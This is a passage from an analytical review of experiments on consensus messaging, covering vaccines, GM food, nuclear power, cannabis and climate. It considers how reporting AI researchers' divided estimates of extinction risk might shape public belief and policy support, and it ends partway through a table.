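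Results on vaccines are mixed. *When experts matter* (Lyons, Mérola and colleagues, 2023) reports preregistered experiments with 5,087 people in Spain, in which no version of a consensus message changed beliefs about vaccines. *COVID-19 vaccine skeptics are persuaded by pro-vaccine expert consensus messaging* (Białek, Meyers and colleagues, 2023), whose participants included Poles, reports a more positive result. According to Czarnek and Kossowska, the message had a small effect on people whose initial views were unfavourable or middling, and none on people who were already favourable.

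*Expert consensus messaging as a lever* tested whether hearing about the consensus first would protect people against vaccine misinformation. The full sample did not support the main hypotheses, and the expected pattern appeared only among people who passed a manipulation check. This is weak support, because people who pass such a check may differ from those who fail it in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

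### Czech doctors and COVID-19 vaccination

The best evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour comes from the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues first surveyed doctors in February 2021 through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 90% had received one or intended to, and 95% would recommend vaccination to healthy patients. About a quarter of the doctors contacted took part, but their answers were consistent with the 88% of Czech doctors who later got vaccinated without being legally required to.

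Most people, however, thought doctors' opinions varied widely. In a sample of 2,101 adults that resembled the Czech population, the average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines and 57% wanted to be vaccinated. The most common guess for both was 50%, and about nine in ten people guessed too low. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists contributed to this misperception by giving supporters and sceptics equal time.

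On 15 March 2021, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the sample three charts of the doctors' answers, each with a short written summary. The other half saw nothing about the doctors. The researchers then surveyed everyone repeatedly until the end of November. At the start, only 9% of the sample had received a vaccine, and most people were not yet eligible.

Two weeks after seeing the charts, people estimated doctors' trust 5 points higher than the control group did, and doctors' willingness to get vaccinated 6 points higher. The difference in actual vaccination emerged gradually as more people became eligible. From July to November, when any adult could easily get a vaccine, the vaccination rate was 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts. The lower figure comes from the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. The higher one adjusts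 for the fact that, by chance, the group who saw the charts started out slightly less vaccinated and slightly more pessimistic about doctors' views.

Between 70% and 75% of the control group got vaccinated, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about 13 to 16%. The difference did not shrink over the five months, and willingness to have a booster was also about 4 points higher. The effect on vaccination is a total effect, so it does not depend on a mediation model.

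Participants might have falsely claimed to be vaccinated to please the researchers. To check, the researchers had a different survey company ask the same participants about their vaccination status. Only two people who had reported a vaccination in the main survey denied it, one from each group. The researchers also asked for details from official vaccination certificates, and people who had seen the charts were no less willing or able to supply them.

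### Why the Czech message may have worked

The vaccine experiments differ in how much people underestimated the consensus and in how far they corrected themselves:

| Experiment | Estimate without the message | Figure in the message | Rise in perceived consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Linden and colleagues, United States, 2015 | 84% | 90% | 6 points | More support for vaccines, very uncertain in size |
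| Czarnek and Kossowska, Poland, 2021 | 74% | 97% | 9 to 10 points; about 6 after a week | No systematic change in attitudes |
| Czarnek and Kossowska, Poland, 2022 | 67% | 97% | About 10 points | No reliable change in attitudes or intentions |
| Bartoš and colleagues, Czech Republic, 2021 | 57 to 61% | 89 to 90% | 5 to 6 points after two weeks | Vaccination up 3.5 to 4.4 points |

Czechs started with the lowest estimates of the consensus, and the effect on vaccination came mainly from people who had underestimated it. But a larger correction cannot fully explain the Czech result, because the lasting rise in perceived consensus was about the same in Poland, where attitudes did not change.

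Timing is a more likely explanation for the difference. The Czech participants saw the charts before most of them could get a vaccine, when many had not yet decided whether to get one. By the time of the Polish experiments, vaccines had been freely available for months and roughly half the population had still not taken one. Czarnek and Kossowska suggest that opinions had hardened by then, and point out that Białek and colleagues found their small effect in July 2021, soon after the vaccines became available.

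The source may also have mattered. Poles read about "medical scientists", whereas Czechs read about practising doctors, the people they would ask for advice. Besides the doctors' opinion that the vaccines were safe, the charts showed that the doctors were taking the vaccine themselves, which is hard to dismiss as insincere.

The researchers also measured different outcomes. Vaccination is a yes-or-no decision, so a slight push is enough to change the outcome for someone who is close to the line. The Czech increase of 4 points from a base of about 73% is a d of roughly 0.09, no larger than the effect on policy support in the 2019 climate experiment. The Czech result is impressive because it involved real behaviour and lasted for months, but the message was not unusually persuasive. An effect of that size on willingness to have a booster would have been at the limit of what the second Polish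 experiment could detect, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

The experiments cannot show which of these explanations is right, and the explanations have different implications for AI. If timing was decisive, a message about extinction risk could benefit from reaching people before they have firm opinions. If the Czech message worked because it led to a simple personal decision, a message about AI would probably work less well, since people who become worried about AI have no equivalent to getting a free vaccination.

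### Genetically modified food

In an early study of GM food, *Applying the Gateway Belief Model to Genetically Modified Food Perceptions*, Dixon (2016) told people in two online experiments that 90% of scientists believe GM foods are safe to eat. The message had no overall effect on belief in their safety, although a mediation model found an indirect effect through perceived consensus in the second experiment. People who were initially unsupportive of GM food, the group a campaign would most want to reach, responded less than others.

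In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson did find a total effect on belief, and suggested that the wording of the messages might explain the difference. The Spanish experiments by Lyons and colleagues are stronger evidence because they were large and preregistered. The same consensus messages that failed for vaccines raised both perceived consensus on GM food and belief that it is safe, and reduced support for banning it. The effects were modest. The researchers note that misperceptions about GM food were especially common in their sample, so there was more to correct.

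The fall in support for a ban is notable because policy support is usually the hardest outcome to change. However, someone who accepts that a food is safe no longer has the main reason to ban it. Climate policies and most AI policies follow less directly from beliefs about the risk.

*Correcting Misperceptions About Genetically Modified Food on Social Media* (Bode, Vraga and Tully, 2021) tested a more realistic format, in which expert organisations pointed out the scientific consensus on social media. This corrected people's estimates of the consensus, and the paper reports that the corrected estimates in turn reduced misperceptions about GM food and increased related consumption. The number of "likes" made no difference. The evidence that the effects occurred in this order comes from the same kind of mediation analysis as in the climate studies, so the most secure finding is that the messages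 corrected people's estimates of the consensus.

Landrum and Slater note that several researchers who tried to extend the gateway belief model did not replicate its findings. In *The Role of Trust in Communicating Scientific Consensus*, Suldovsky and Akin (2023) found that a consensus message reduced the environmental risks people saw in genetically engineered crops on average, but backfired among people with little trust in industry scientists. This could matter for AI because many of the best-known AI experts work for the companies that build it.

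### Teaching people what a consensus is

Someone who learns that 92% of scientists agree may see no reason to care. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, tried to address this by explaining why scientific agreement is informative before reporting it. Their three experiments involved more than 1,500 Americans who held beliefs that most scientists reject.

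*Teaching people the value of scientific consensus* (Young, 2021) describes the experiment on GM food. The 854 participants all believed that genetically engineered food is worse for health than other food. Some of them studied an infographic on how a consensus develops and why it helps in judging a new claim. It taught them to look for a statement of consensus, check who made it and consider whether the people who agree are experts on the subject. They then practised these steps and received feedback.

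Participants next read a news article about a banana engineered to resist a fungus. Some read a version that said 92% of biomedical scientists with PhDs considered GM food as safe to eat as other food. These participants became more favourable towards GM food than the others, and their beliefs changed more if they had also received the training. This suggests that Dixon's sceptics could be persuaded.

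The training did not have the same benefit in a very similar experiment with people who doubted that humans are the main cause of climate change. Van Stekelenburg told Newswise that Americans trust climate scientists less than biomedical scientists, which may explain the difference. The sceptics may also have heard about the consensus many times and decided to disregard it. *Letter to the Editors of Psychological Science* (2021), a published reply, argued that the method is unlikely to correct false beliefs in most areas of science.

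For AI extinction risk, the training could be counterproductive. Someone who has learned to look for a consensus will not find one among AI researchers, and might conclude that the warning deserves little attention. Campaigners would instead have to teach that a warning from a minority of experts, or a low probability of disaster, can justify caution when the possible harm is extreme. The two-step experiments did not test that lesson.

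### Reassuring and alarming messages

The vaccine and GM food messages discussed so far report near-unanimous agreement on a reassuring factual claim. A message about human extinction would give people something new to fear, and that fear might make them respond to the message more strongly or reject it.

The climate message partly tests whether good and bad news have different effects, since it reports that scientists nearly all agree on an unwelcome fact. In the meta-analysis, it changed belief by 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the GM food message, so there is no sign that people are much less willing to accept an unwelcome consensus. But the two topics also differ in how political they are, how familiar the consensus is and how much people trust the scientists, and any of these differences could hide an effect of good or bad news.

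COVID-19 is a closer comparison because researchers tested messages about the danger of the disease as well as the safety of the vaccines. Czarnek and Kossowska describe an experiment by Kerr and van der Linden (2021), in which telling people that scientists agree the disease is serious increased support for mask mandates, quarantine for travellers and bans on social gatherings. This is the most favourable precedent for an AI warning in the vaccine and GM food literature, because a consensus about a danger raised support for restrictions. However, the participants were living through a pandemic, and the news was widely reporting the deaths that scientists were warning about. Czarnek and Kossowska also cite Chockalingam and colleagues, who found that consensus messages about the threat of COVID-19 and about immunisation did not correct misinformation.

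*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in *Science*, compared the effects of alarming and reassuring statements on the same topic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to say on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. Under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, it replaced this with a text saying that studies have not ruled out a link and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting one. According to *Words matter*, an article from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, the researchers randomly assigned 2,989 American adults to read the old text, the new text or neither.

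Nautilus' *Vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation* reports that people who read the new text thought side effects more likely, felt less certain that vaccines are safe and were less willing to get vaccinated than people who read the old one. A few alarming sentences from an official source can therefore produce different attitudes from a few reassuring ones. But the new text may have frightened people, the old one may have reassured them, or both. Separating these effects requires comparing each group with the people who read neither text.

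The new CDC text also differs from a consensus warning. It says that whether vaccines are dangerous is an open question, not that experts agree they are, and it accuses the authorities of ignoring evidence. This may cause alarm by damaging trust in experts, whereas a warning from AI researchers would depend on that trust.

The experiments on vaccines and GM food described here don't show whether an alarming message would persuade more or fewer people than a reassuring one, because none of them compared the two while keeping the topic and the level of agreement the same. Researchers could do this by telling one group that 90% of toxicologists consider an unfamiliar food additive safe, telling another that 90% consider it harmful, and comparing both with a group told nothing.

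## What happens when the reported agreement is only partial

Surveys find that AI researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction range widely, so campaigners cannot truthfully say that nearly all of them agree, as they can about the relevant scientists on climate change, vaccines or GM food. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers reported agreement of about two-thirds, varied the percentage, or described scientists as divided.

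A figure such as 65% is harder to interpret than 97%, because readers learn both that most scientists hold a view and that about a third do not. Hearing it will raise the estimates of people who had assumed that scientists were evenly split and lower the estimates of those who had assumed near-unanimity.

### The same figure on two topics

Kerr and Wilson tested a low consensus figure in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*. They had 696 psychology students in New Zealand read one of four statements or none. Two statements said that, in a recent survey, 97% or 63% of climate scientists agreed that climate change is happening and caused by humans. The other two gave the same percentages for food scientists who agree that GM food is safe to eat. Students surveyed earlier had guessed that about 80% of climate scientists agree, so the two figures were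 each about 17 points away from the usual guess.

Students estimated the consensus on both topics before and after reading. Between the two estimates, they typed in the percentage they had read, to show that they had noticed it, and took a short science quiz. They stated their own beliefs only at the end.

| Statement | Estimated agreement before | Estimated agreement after | Own belief (1 to 7) |
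|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, 97% | 79% | 92% | 5.47 |
| Climate change, 63% | 79% | 67% | 5.44 |
| Climate change, no statement | 80% | 80% | 5.44 |
| GM food, 97% | 57% | 87% | 4.37 |
| GM food, 63% | 64% | 64% | Left out of the main comparison |
| GM food, no statement | 57% | 58% | 4.02 |

On climate change, students' estimates of the consensus moved about equally far in both directions, but their belief did not change with them. Students who read 97% and students who read 63% ended up 25 points apart in their estimates of scientific agreement but only 0.03 points apart (give or take about 0.2) in their own belief. In the average consensus experiment, belief changes about a fifth as much as perceived consensus. At that rate, the difference in belief here would have been roughly 0.25 points or more, slightly outside the margin of error.

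Kerr and Wilson suggest that the 97% message may have failed because the students already accepted climate change so firmly that few were willing to increase their belief. That cannot explain why the 63% message also failed to lower their belief, which had plenty of room to fall. The students had probably heard about climate change for years, and one sentence about a survey may have given them little reason to reconsider.

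For GM food, by contrast, the 97% message raised perceived consensus by 30 points and belief by 0.35 points (d of about 0.3) compared with no statement. Belief changed about a fifth as much as perceived consensus, as it does on average. These students started with much lower estimates of the consensus and less settled views of their own.

After the 63% message about GM food, the spread of students' estimates fell from 24 points to 9, but the average stayed at 64%. Students who had guessed low moved up towards 63% and students who had guessed high moved down, so the changes cancelled out in the average. A message giving AI researchers' median estimate could easily have the same effect, and reporting only averages would hide it.

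Kerr and Wilson nevertheless conclude that perceived consensus influences belief about climate change. They base this on a mediation model in which the 97% message raised belief by 0.16 points, although students who read the message ended up with almost the same beliefs as students who read nothing. The model has the same weakness as the mediation models in the climate experiments. Even in this model, the 63% message had no reliable effect on belief.

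### Nuclear power

Kerr and Wilson made up their 63% figures, but an experiment on nuclear power used a real one, from a 2015 Pew Research Center survey in which 65% of scientists favoured building more nuclear power plants. The survey covered scientists in general, not energy specialists in particular. The figure also measures support for a policy, so it is more like the share of AI researchers who favour regulation than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

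The researchers recruited 1,634 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each person estimated what percentage of one group (scientists, their own political party or the opposing party) supported expanding nuclear energy. They then saw the survey figure for that group and estimated again. Finally, they rated nuclear power on scales such as unsafe to safe and dirty to clean, and answered questions about their interest and trust in science.

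The scientists' figure raised people's estimates of scientists' support by 9 points more than the party figures raised estimates of a party's support. The published averages imply increases of about 12 and 3 points. A figure of 65% can therefore raise perceived consensus if people had expected a lower one.

The researchers predicted that learning how many scientists favour nuclear power would make people view it more favourably. In their mediation model, however, larger rises in estimated agreement were associated with less favourable views of nuclear power and with less trust and interest in science, so the estimated indirect effect of the message was harmful. The researchers suggest that people feel bad when they learn they were wrong, and that this feeling affects their other answers.

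A simpler explanation is that participants estimated scientific agreement twice but rated nuclear power only once, so the model compared the change in one answer with the level of the other. The people who raised their estimates most would mainly be those who started with low ones. If they already disliked nuclear power, large increases would go with unfavourable views, whatever effect the message had.

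An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose half the participants guess that 35% of scientists support nuclear power and rate it 4 out of 7, while the other half guess 65% and rate it 5. Everyone reads the true figure of 65%, and nobody changes their opinion of nuclear power. The people who raised their estimates by 30 points now rate it one point lower than the people who did not change theirs, or 0.033 points lower for each point of revision. Combined with a 9-point effect on perceived consensus, this gives an indirect effect of:

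9 × (−0.033) = −0.3 points

In the model, a message that had no effect would appear harmful. People who give low estimates of scientific agreement also tend to hold unfavourable opinions, as the strong correlations in the Polish vaccine survey show.

The researchers also report that people with larger revisions had more favourable attitudes, which seems to contradict their model. But the published statistics fit a test that treats each size of revision as a separate category. Such a test cannot show that attitudes improve as revisions get larger, only that they differ between categories.

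Comparing average attitudes between the groups would avoid these problems, but it would not isolate the effect of the scientists' figure, because every participant saw some figure. In a 2022 Gallup poll, 60% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy. Republicans in the comparison group who read that most of their party agrees may also have become more supportive of nuclear power, which would hide a benefit of the scientists' figure. Democrats who read that most of their party disagrees may have become less supportive, making the scientists' figure look more effective than it was.

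The party figures also produced what the researchers liken to a backfire effect. People who saw their own party's figure raised their estimates by 7 points less than people who saw the opposing party's figure. That could be resistance, or people may have overestimated support within their own party and then corrected themselves.

Recruiting through Mechanical Turk is a lesser problem. Critics have accused its users of answering carelessly, and this sample was more educated and more often white than the country as a whole. But careless answers usually make an effect look smaller and would not normally reverse it. The experiment is good evidence that a 65% message can change perceived consensus, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the message improves or worsens attitudes.

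### Medicinal cannabis and the effect of asking first

Asking people to estimate the consensus before they see a message may change how they respond to it. Landrum, Davis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, using messages about cannabis as a treatment for chronic pain. In the study, 935 American adults answered questions about scientists' views, their own views and legalisation a week before seeing a message, and again afterwards. Another 610 answered only afterwards.

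Within each sample, the researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three texts, all attributed to the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. One said that 97% of medical scientists agree that cannabis is an effective treatment for chronic pain in adults. Nobody has established the true share, and the researchers borrowed the figure from climate messages for comparison. Another gave a National Academies panel's actual conclusion, that there is substantial evidence the treatment works. The control text said researchers were still investigating CBD, a compound in cannabis that does not make people high.

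Among people questioned only afterwards, the 97% message worked much as the gateway belief model predicts. Its total effects, compared with the control text, were to raise their estimate of scientific agreement by 12 points and to increase both their belief that cannabis relieves chronic pain and their support for legalising medical and recreational cannabis for adults.

Among people who had also been surveyed a week earlier, the message raised estimated agreement by only 6 points more than the control text did. Their belief that cannabis works declined from the first survey to the second, whichever text they read. Landrum and colleagues suspect that being asked about cannabis twice made people think it was more controversial than they had assumed.

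The same message could therefore look persuasive in one design and useless in another. But the evidence that the early questions caused the difference is only moderate. A difference as large as 12 versus 6 points could easily arise by chance. A combined test of the attitude and policy questions did find that the message worked differently in the two samples (p = 0.03), but the 610 people were recruited a week later, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the questions.

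Other experiments do not show a consistent effect of asking people to estimate the consensus first. In the second Polish experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, perceived consensus rose by about 10 points whether or not people were asked first. Myers and colleagues had half of 809 Americans estimate the climate consensus immediately before reading a text, which for most of them stated the 97% figure. Those who estimated first gave final estimates about 7 points higher than those who did not.

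The timing and content of the questions may explain why the American studies got different results. Someone who guesses 67% and immediately reads 97% can see how far off the guess was. Landrum and colleagues' participants had a week to forget their guesses, and they had also recorded their own opinions, which may have made them want to stay consistent. For AI, a short quiz in which people guess the experts' answer and then see it might therefore be a better format than a long survey followed by a message, although these cannabis and climate experiments don't show that the quiz would change policy support.

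The control text may have exaggerated the cannabis result. When Landrum and colleagues asked people for the text's main point, 87% chose the answer that research on cannabis was still going on. If the text made people less sure that cannabis works, part of the apparent benefit of the 97% message came from increased doubt in the control group. The researchers doubt that this happened, because the text did not deny that cannabis works.

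The result for the text about substantial evidence is more informative for communicators who want to be accurate, because that text described the expert conclusion correctly. Among people questioned only after reading, it did not reliably increase belief or support compared with the control text. Their estimates of the share of scientists who agree were 6 points lower than the control group's, a difference that could be due to chance. Myers and colleagues found much the same for climate change. People who read that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agree estimated the share at 62% on average, compared with 63% among people who read no such statement and 78% among people who read "97.5%".

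Readers evidently do not assume a high number when a message omits the figure. These results suggest that vague wording, such as saying that "many experts" are worried, may do little to change what people think experts believe. Campaigners may be tempted to use such wording about AI risk because the honest alternative is usually a modest percentage.

### Whether a message fails below some percentage

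Landrum and colleagues point out that studies with figures below 97% have tended to find weaker effects. On GM food, Dixon's message of 90% agreement had no overall effect on belief, while Kerr and Wilson's 97% message did. But these experiments also differed in participants, country and wording. To find out whether the percentage matters, researchers have to vary it at random while keeping the topic the same.

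Johnson (2018), in *"Counting votes" in public responses to scientific disputes*, tested partial agreement in the most detail. He had 2,600 Americans read a mock news article about a dispute between two groups of scientists. The articles covered eight subjects, including dietary salt and dark matter, and thirteen splits of opinion, from 100% on one side through 50–50 to 100% on the other. The split had an indirect effect on how much agreement readers perceived, and less effect on their attitudes to the topic or to science. The effects were small whether Johnson analysed the exact proportions or compared a consensus with a near-consensus.

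This is some evidence against a sharp drop in persuasion just below unanimity. However, only about 200 people read each split. By the rule of thumb that each group needs about 16/d² people, the experiment can reliably detect a difference between two particular splits only if d is about 0.28 or more, which is over twice the average effect of a consensus message on belief. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a gradual decline from a modest drop at, say, 80%.

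Lyons and colleagues also varied the reported degree of consensus in their Spanish experiments on vaccines and GM food, and a higher degree did not have consistent effects. Their messages did change beliefs about GM food, so on that topic, hearing that scientists agree may have mattered more than hearing exactly how much they agree.

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied the level of scientific certainty in a survey experiment and found that even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy. If that holds generally, a consensus loses much of its persuasive power unless it is nearly complete, and a message reporting two-thirds agreement would have lost that much.

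The conflict with Kerr and Wilson, whose 63% message did not weaken belief in climate change, may arise because the studies measured different outcomes. People can believe a problem is real and still take disagreement among scientists as a reason to delay an expensive policy. Disagreement among scientists about AI could likewise reduce support for regulation, even among people who still think the risk is serious.

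The failure of the added sentence about a climate crisis does not establish a threshold at 88% either. Only 44.5% of participants in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* had guessed below that figure, so for more than half, the sentence gave a figure no higher than their own guess. In the German sample, the average guess was slightly above 88%.

No single cut-off determines whether a message raises perceived consensus. Reporting 63% agreement lowered people's estimates of the consensus on climate change and left the average estimate unchanged for GM food, while reporting 65% raised estimates for nuclear power. People's earlier guesses explain the climate and GM food results, and probably the nuclear result too. There could still be a threshold for changing belief or policy support, but these experiments do not identify one.

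For AI, the percentage also depends on how the communicator defines agreement. If the median researcher gives extinction a 5% chance, then at least half of researchers put the risk at 5% or higher. The share who put it at 10% or higher will be smaller, and the share who put it above zero will be larger. A campaigner could truthfully quote any of these figures from the same survey. Someone who wanted to play down the risk could report the share who put it below 10%, which would sound like a reassuring consensus.

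### Telling people that experts disagree

Some experiments describe a disagreement without giving a percentage. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) covers 48 experiments and separates disagreement among scientists from other kinds of uncertainty, such as uncertainty in a measurement. Most of the harmful effects, including lower credibility and weaker belief, came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement or conflict.

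A single survey of AI researchers contains both kinds of uncertainty. A median estimate of 5% expresses uncertainty about the future, while the range of answers shows that the experts disagree. The review's findings suggest that reporting only the median would damage credibility less than also reporting the range.

The harm from reporting disagreement appears to be small. A 2025 meta-analysis found that communicating disagreement made attitudes slightly less favorable on average (d = −0.12). *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* tested four kinds of uncertainty, including disagreement, on 2,247 Americans, using messages about climate change, GM food labels, and hazardous machinery. The uncertainty usually made no difference to belief, credibility, or what people intended to do.

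A small effect can still matter here because the benefit of a consensus message is also small. The average loss from reporting disagreement, 0.12, is as large as the average gain in belief from reporting near-unanimity. The two figures come from different experiments that measured different outcomes, so we can't assume they cancel out. Still, they give no reason to expect that a message about divided experts would be half as persuasive as one about united experts, and it might not persuade at all.

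Trust seems less vulnerable than belief to reports of uncertainty. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect, though some of these may have been too small to detect a slight loss of trust. The pooled result still suggests that an organisation can admit to uncertainty about AI without much damage to its reputation.

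Readers may also hear about the disagreement from someone else. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, researchers showed people the 97% message alongside a real petition claiming that there is no scientific consensus, and the petition largely cancelled the message's benefit. Warning people about such misinformation first preserved up to two-thirds of the benefit.

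Opponents of an AI campaign would have an easier task than the petition's organisers, because they could quote respected researchers who consider the risk negligible. The warning worked by preparing people for a false claim that experts disagree. Experts do disagree about AI extinction risk, so a campaigner could not honestly give the same warning, and would do better to mention the disagreement before an opponent does.

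Reporting disagreement about AI could still raise concern, depending on what people already believe. Someone who thinks no serious AI researcher worries about extinction has reason to become more concerned on hearing that researchers are divided, whereas someone who thinks all climate scientists agree has reason to become less sure on hearing the same about them. Experiments on climate change and other topics with a well-known scientific majority mostly test this second change, from agreement to doubt. A test on AI would have to compare a message about divided experts with no message, and separately analyse people who had expected experts to be worried and those who had expected them to be unconcerned.

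## What theories of persuasion predict for AI extinction risk

Psychologists have four main explanations of how people respond to expert agreement. Three of them predict that the 97% climate message will make people more concerned, so the climate experiments cannot easily show which of the three is right. The explanations differ on how people would respond to a message that the median AI researcher gives extinction a 5% chance, and some people could become less concerned.

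### Why agreement might persuade

One explanation is that the message corrects a mistaken belief about what other people think. People want to get this right but often misjudge it. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of binge drinking, which many people believe is more common than it is. Correcting such a belief often changes behaviour too, because people like to fit in with the group. A climate message corrects people's estimate of the average expert opinion and shows them that experts disagree less than they had thought.

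A median estimate can correct only people's beliefs about the average view, because AI researchers' views vary. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. If correction is what persuades people, the effect of hearing that the median is 5% should depend on what they expected researchers to say.

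Another explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb, "consensus implies correctness", and accept what most experts say without examining the issue. Van der Linden and colleagues say people rely on this rule when they have no strong reason to think harder, and that the message persuades less when someone disputes it. The rule works well with the statement that 97% of scientists agree. But a 5% chance of extinction could reassure people who follow the rule, because the simplest conclusion to draw from the figure is that extinction probably won't happen. Any alarm the message did cause might also fade once a prominent researcher contradicted it.

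People may instead update rationally, treating expert opinion as evidence and judging how strong it is. *Public reception of climate science* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2016) discusses how perceived consensus and the perceived reliability of scientists can limit trust in what scientists say. Independence also matters, because two experts who reached the same view separately provide more evidence than two experts when one copied the other. For AI, this explanation predicts that people's estimates of extinction risk will move towards the experts' figure, and will move further if people think the experts are competent, honest and independent.

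The theory of identity-protective reasoning, by contrast, predicts that people will reject evidence that would put them at odds with their own group, so a consensus message could drive political camps further apart. The climate experiments mostly count against this. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues concluded that the messages were not polarising, and studies of reactance found at most a modest political difference. The theory predicts little resistance to warnings about AI as long as worrying about extinction is not associated with either political side. That could change. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent figure on the American left, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. If the left adopts the warning, some conservatives may reject it for that reason.

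### What people infer about the experts

Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested the idea that people make several judgements at once when they hear about a consensus. For example, 97% agreement might mean that skilled scientists have all found the truth, or that they are biased and would say the same thing whatever the evidence.

The researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, people rated their own belief in that claim and the skill and bias of scientists on both sides. Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of consensus, the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15, and their perceived bias by 0.11.

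A statistical model attributed 45% of the effect on belief to these changed impressions of scientists, mainly the impression that they were skilled. The share was 40% in a second sample and only 9% in a third, so its size is very uncertain. The model also has the same weakness as the mediation models in the gateway studies. Participants also responded to imaginary levels of agreement, one after another, and may have raised their answers because they saw the level rising.

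A randomised part of the study is more convincing. Some participants first read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science. Compared with the control group, they rated the scientists who agreed as about 2 points more skilled, out of 100, and their own belief in human-caused climate change was also about 2 points higher. A paragraph about how scientific institutions limit bias had no clear effect on belief, and neither paragraph changed perceived bias much.

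If these results carry over to AI, wide disagreement could make researchers seem less able to answer the question, which would weaken whatever figure they give. A reassuring paragraph about their methods would also be harder to write, because AI researchers have decades of experience building AI systems but no track record of forecasting extinctions. Disagreement may help in one way, because a divided field does not look like a conspiracy. For about a quarter of participants in the climate study, belief fell on average as agreement rose, and some of them may have found near-unanimity suspicious.

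### When many experts count as few

Condorcet's jury theorem, the mathematical argument for trusting a majority of experts, assumes that they judge more or less independently. Suppose eleven experts each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If all eleven repeat what the same teacher told them, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, as often as the teacher.

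Something similar happens when experts estimate a probability. If n equally accurate experts tend to make the same errors, with a correlation of r between any two of them, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the judgments of 1,000 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as five independent judgments. Surveying another 10,000 experts would barely help, because at that correlation no number of experts can provide more information than five independent ones.

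Nobody knows how correlated AI researchers' judgements are, but many of them have similar training and read the same papers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many experts highly skilled at machine learning knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. Their lack of concern may therefore reflect one shared gap in knowledge more than many separate judgements. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may choose to read about safety, and may then influence one another. The survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the concern came first, but in either case the number of experts on each side overstates the evidence for that side.

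Shared interests have a similar effect. People who work for AI companies might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to make their products seem powerful. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios reports that many people took this for a communications blunder or "fear marketing" before the company's stock market launch. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A warning from someone who has given up their job is harder to explain by self-interest, so it may persuade people who would dismiss the same words from an employee.

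People who trust expert consensus as a rule of thumb will count the experts who agree, even if those experts share the same training or employer. People who update rationally will give such experts less weight. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling only some participants where the surveyed experts work.

### Three kinds of statement about expert opinion

The climate message takes the form "most experts agree that X is true." It can act on the first link of the gateway belief model by changing how many experts people think agree, and on the second by giving people a reason to believe X. Nobody can honestly say that most experts agree AI will cause human extinction, because the median expert estimate of that probability is 5%.

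"The median expert gives X a 5% chance" reports an expert estimate, taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Reporting the median can affect the first link by changing what people think a typical researcher estimates, and the second by changing their own estimate, up or down. Readers still have to decide whether a 5% chance justifies a particular policy.

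In May 2023, many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement makes a recommendation without estimating the risk, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it, as could someone who puts it at 50%. A message about this statement acts most directly on worry and support for policy, and could increase either without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

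A list of signatories also doesn't show what share of experts agree. And whether a risk deserves priority is partly a question of values, and AI researchers have less claim to expertise on values than on how AI works.

Using the second and third kinds of statement together could be a problem for a campaign. People who hear that leading scientists rank AI with nuclear war may infer that those scientists think extinction is likely. If they later hear that the median estimate is 5%, they may feel relieved.

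### How an expert estimate moves different people

The simplest model of rational updating is a weighted average of a person's own estimate and the experts':

new belief = (1 − w) × prior + w × expert estimate

The prior is what the person believed beforehand, and w is the weight they give to the experts, from 0 (ignoring them) to 1 (adopting their figure). The table shows what three people with different priors and a w of 0.3 would believe after hearing either the median or the mean from the 2023 survey.

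| Prior | After hearing 5% (the median) | After hearing 16.2% (the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
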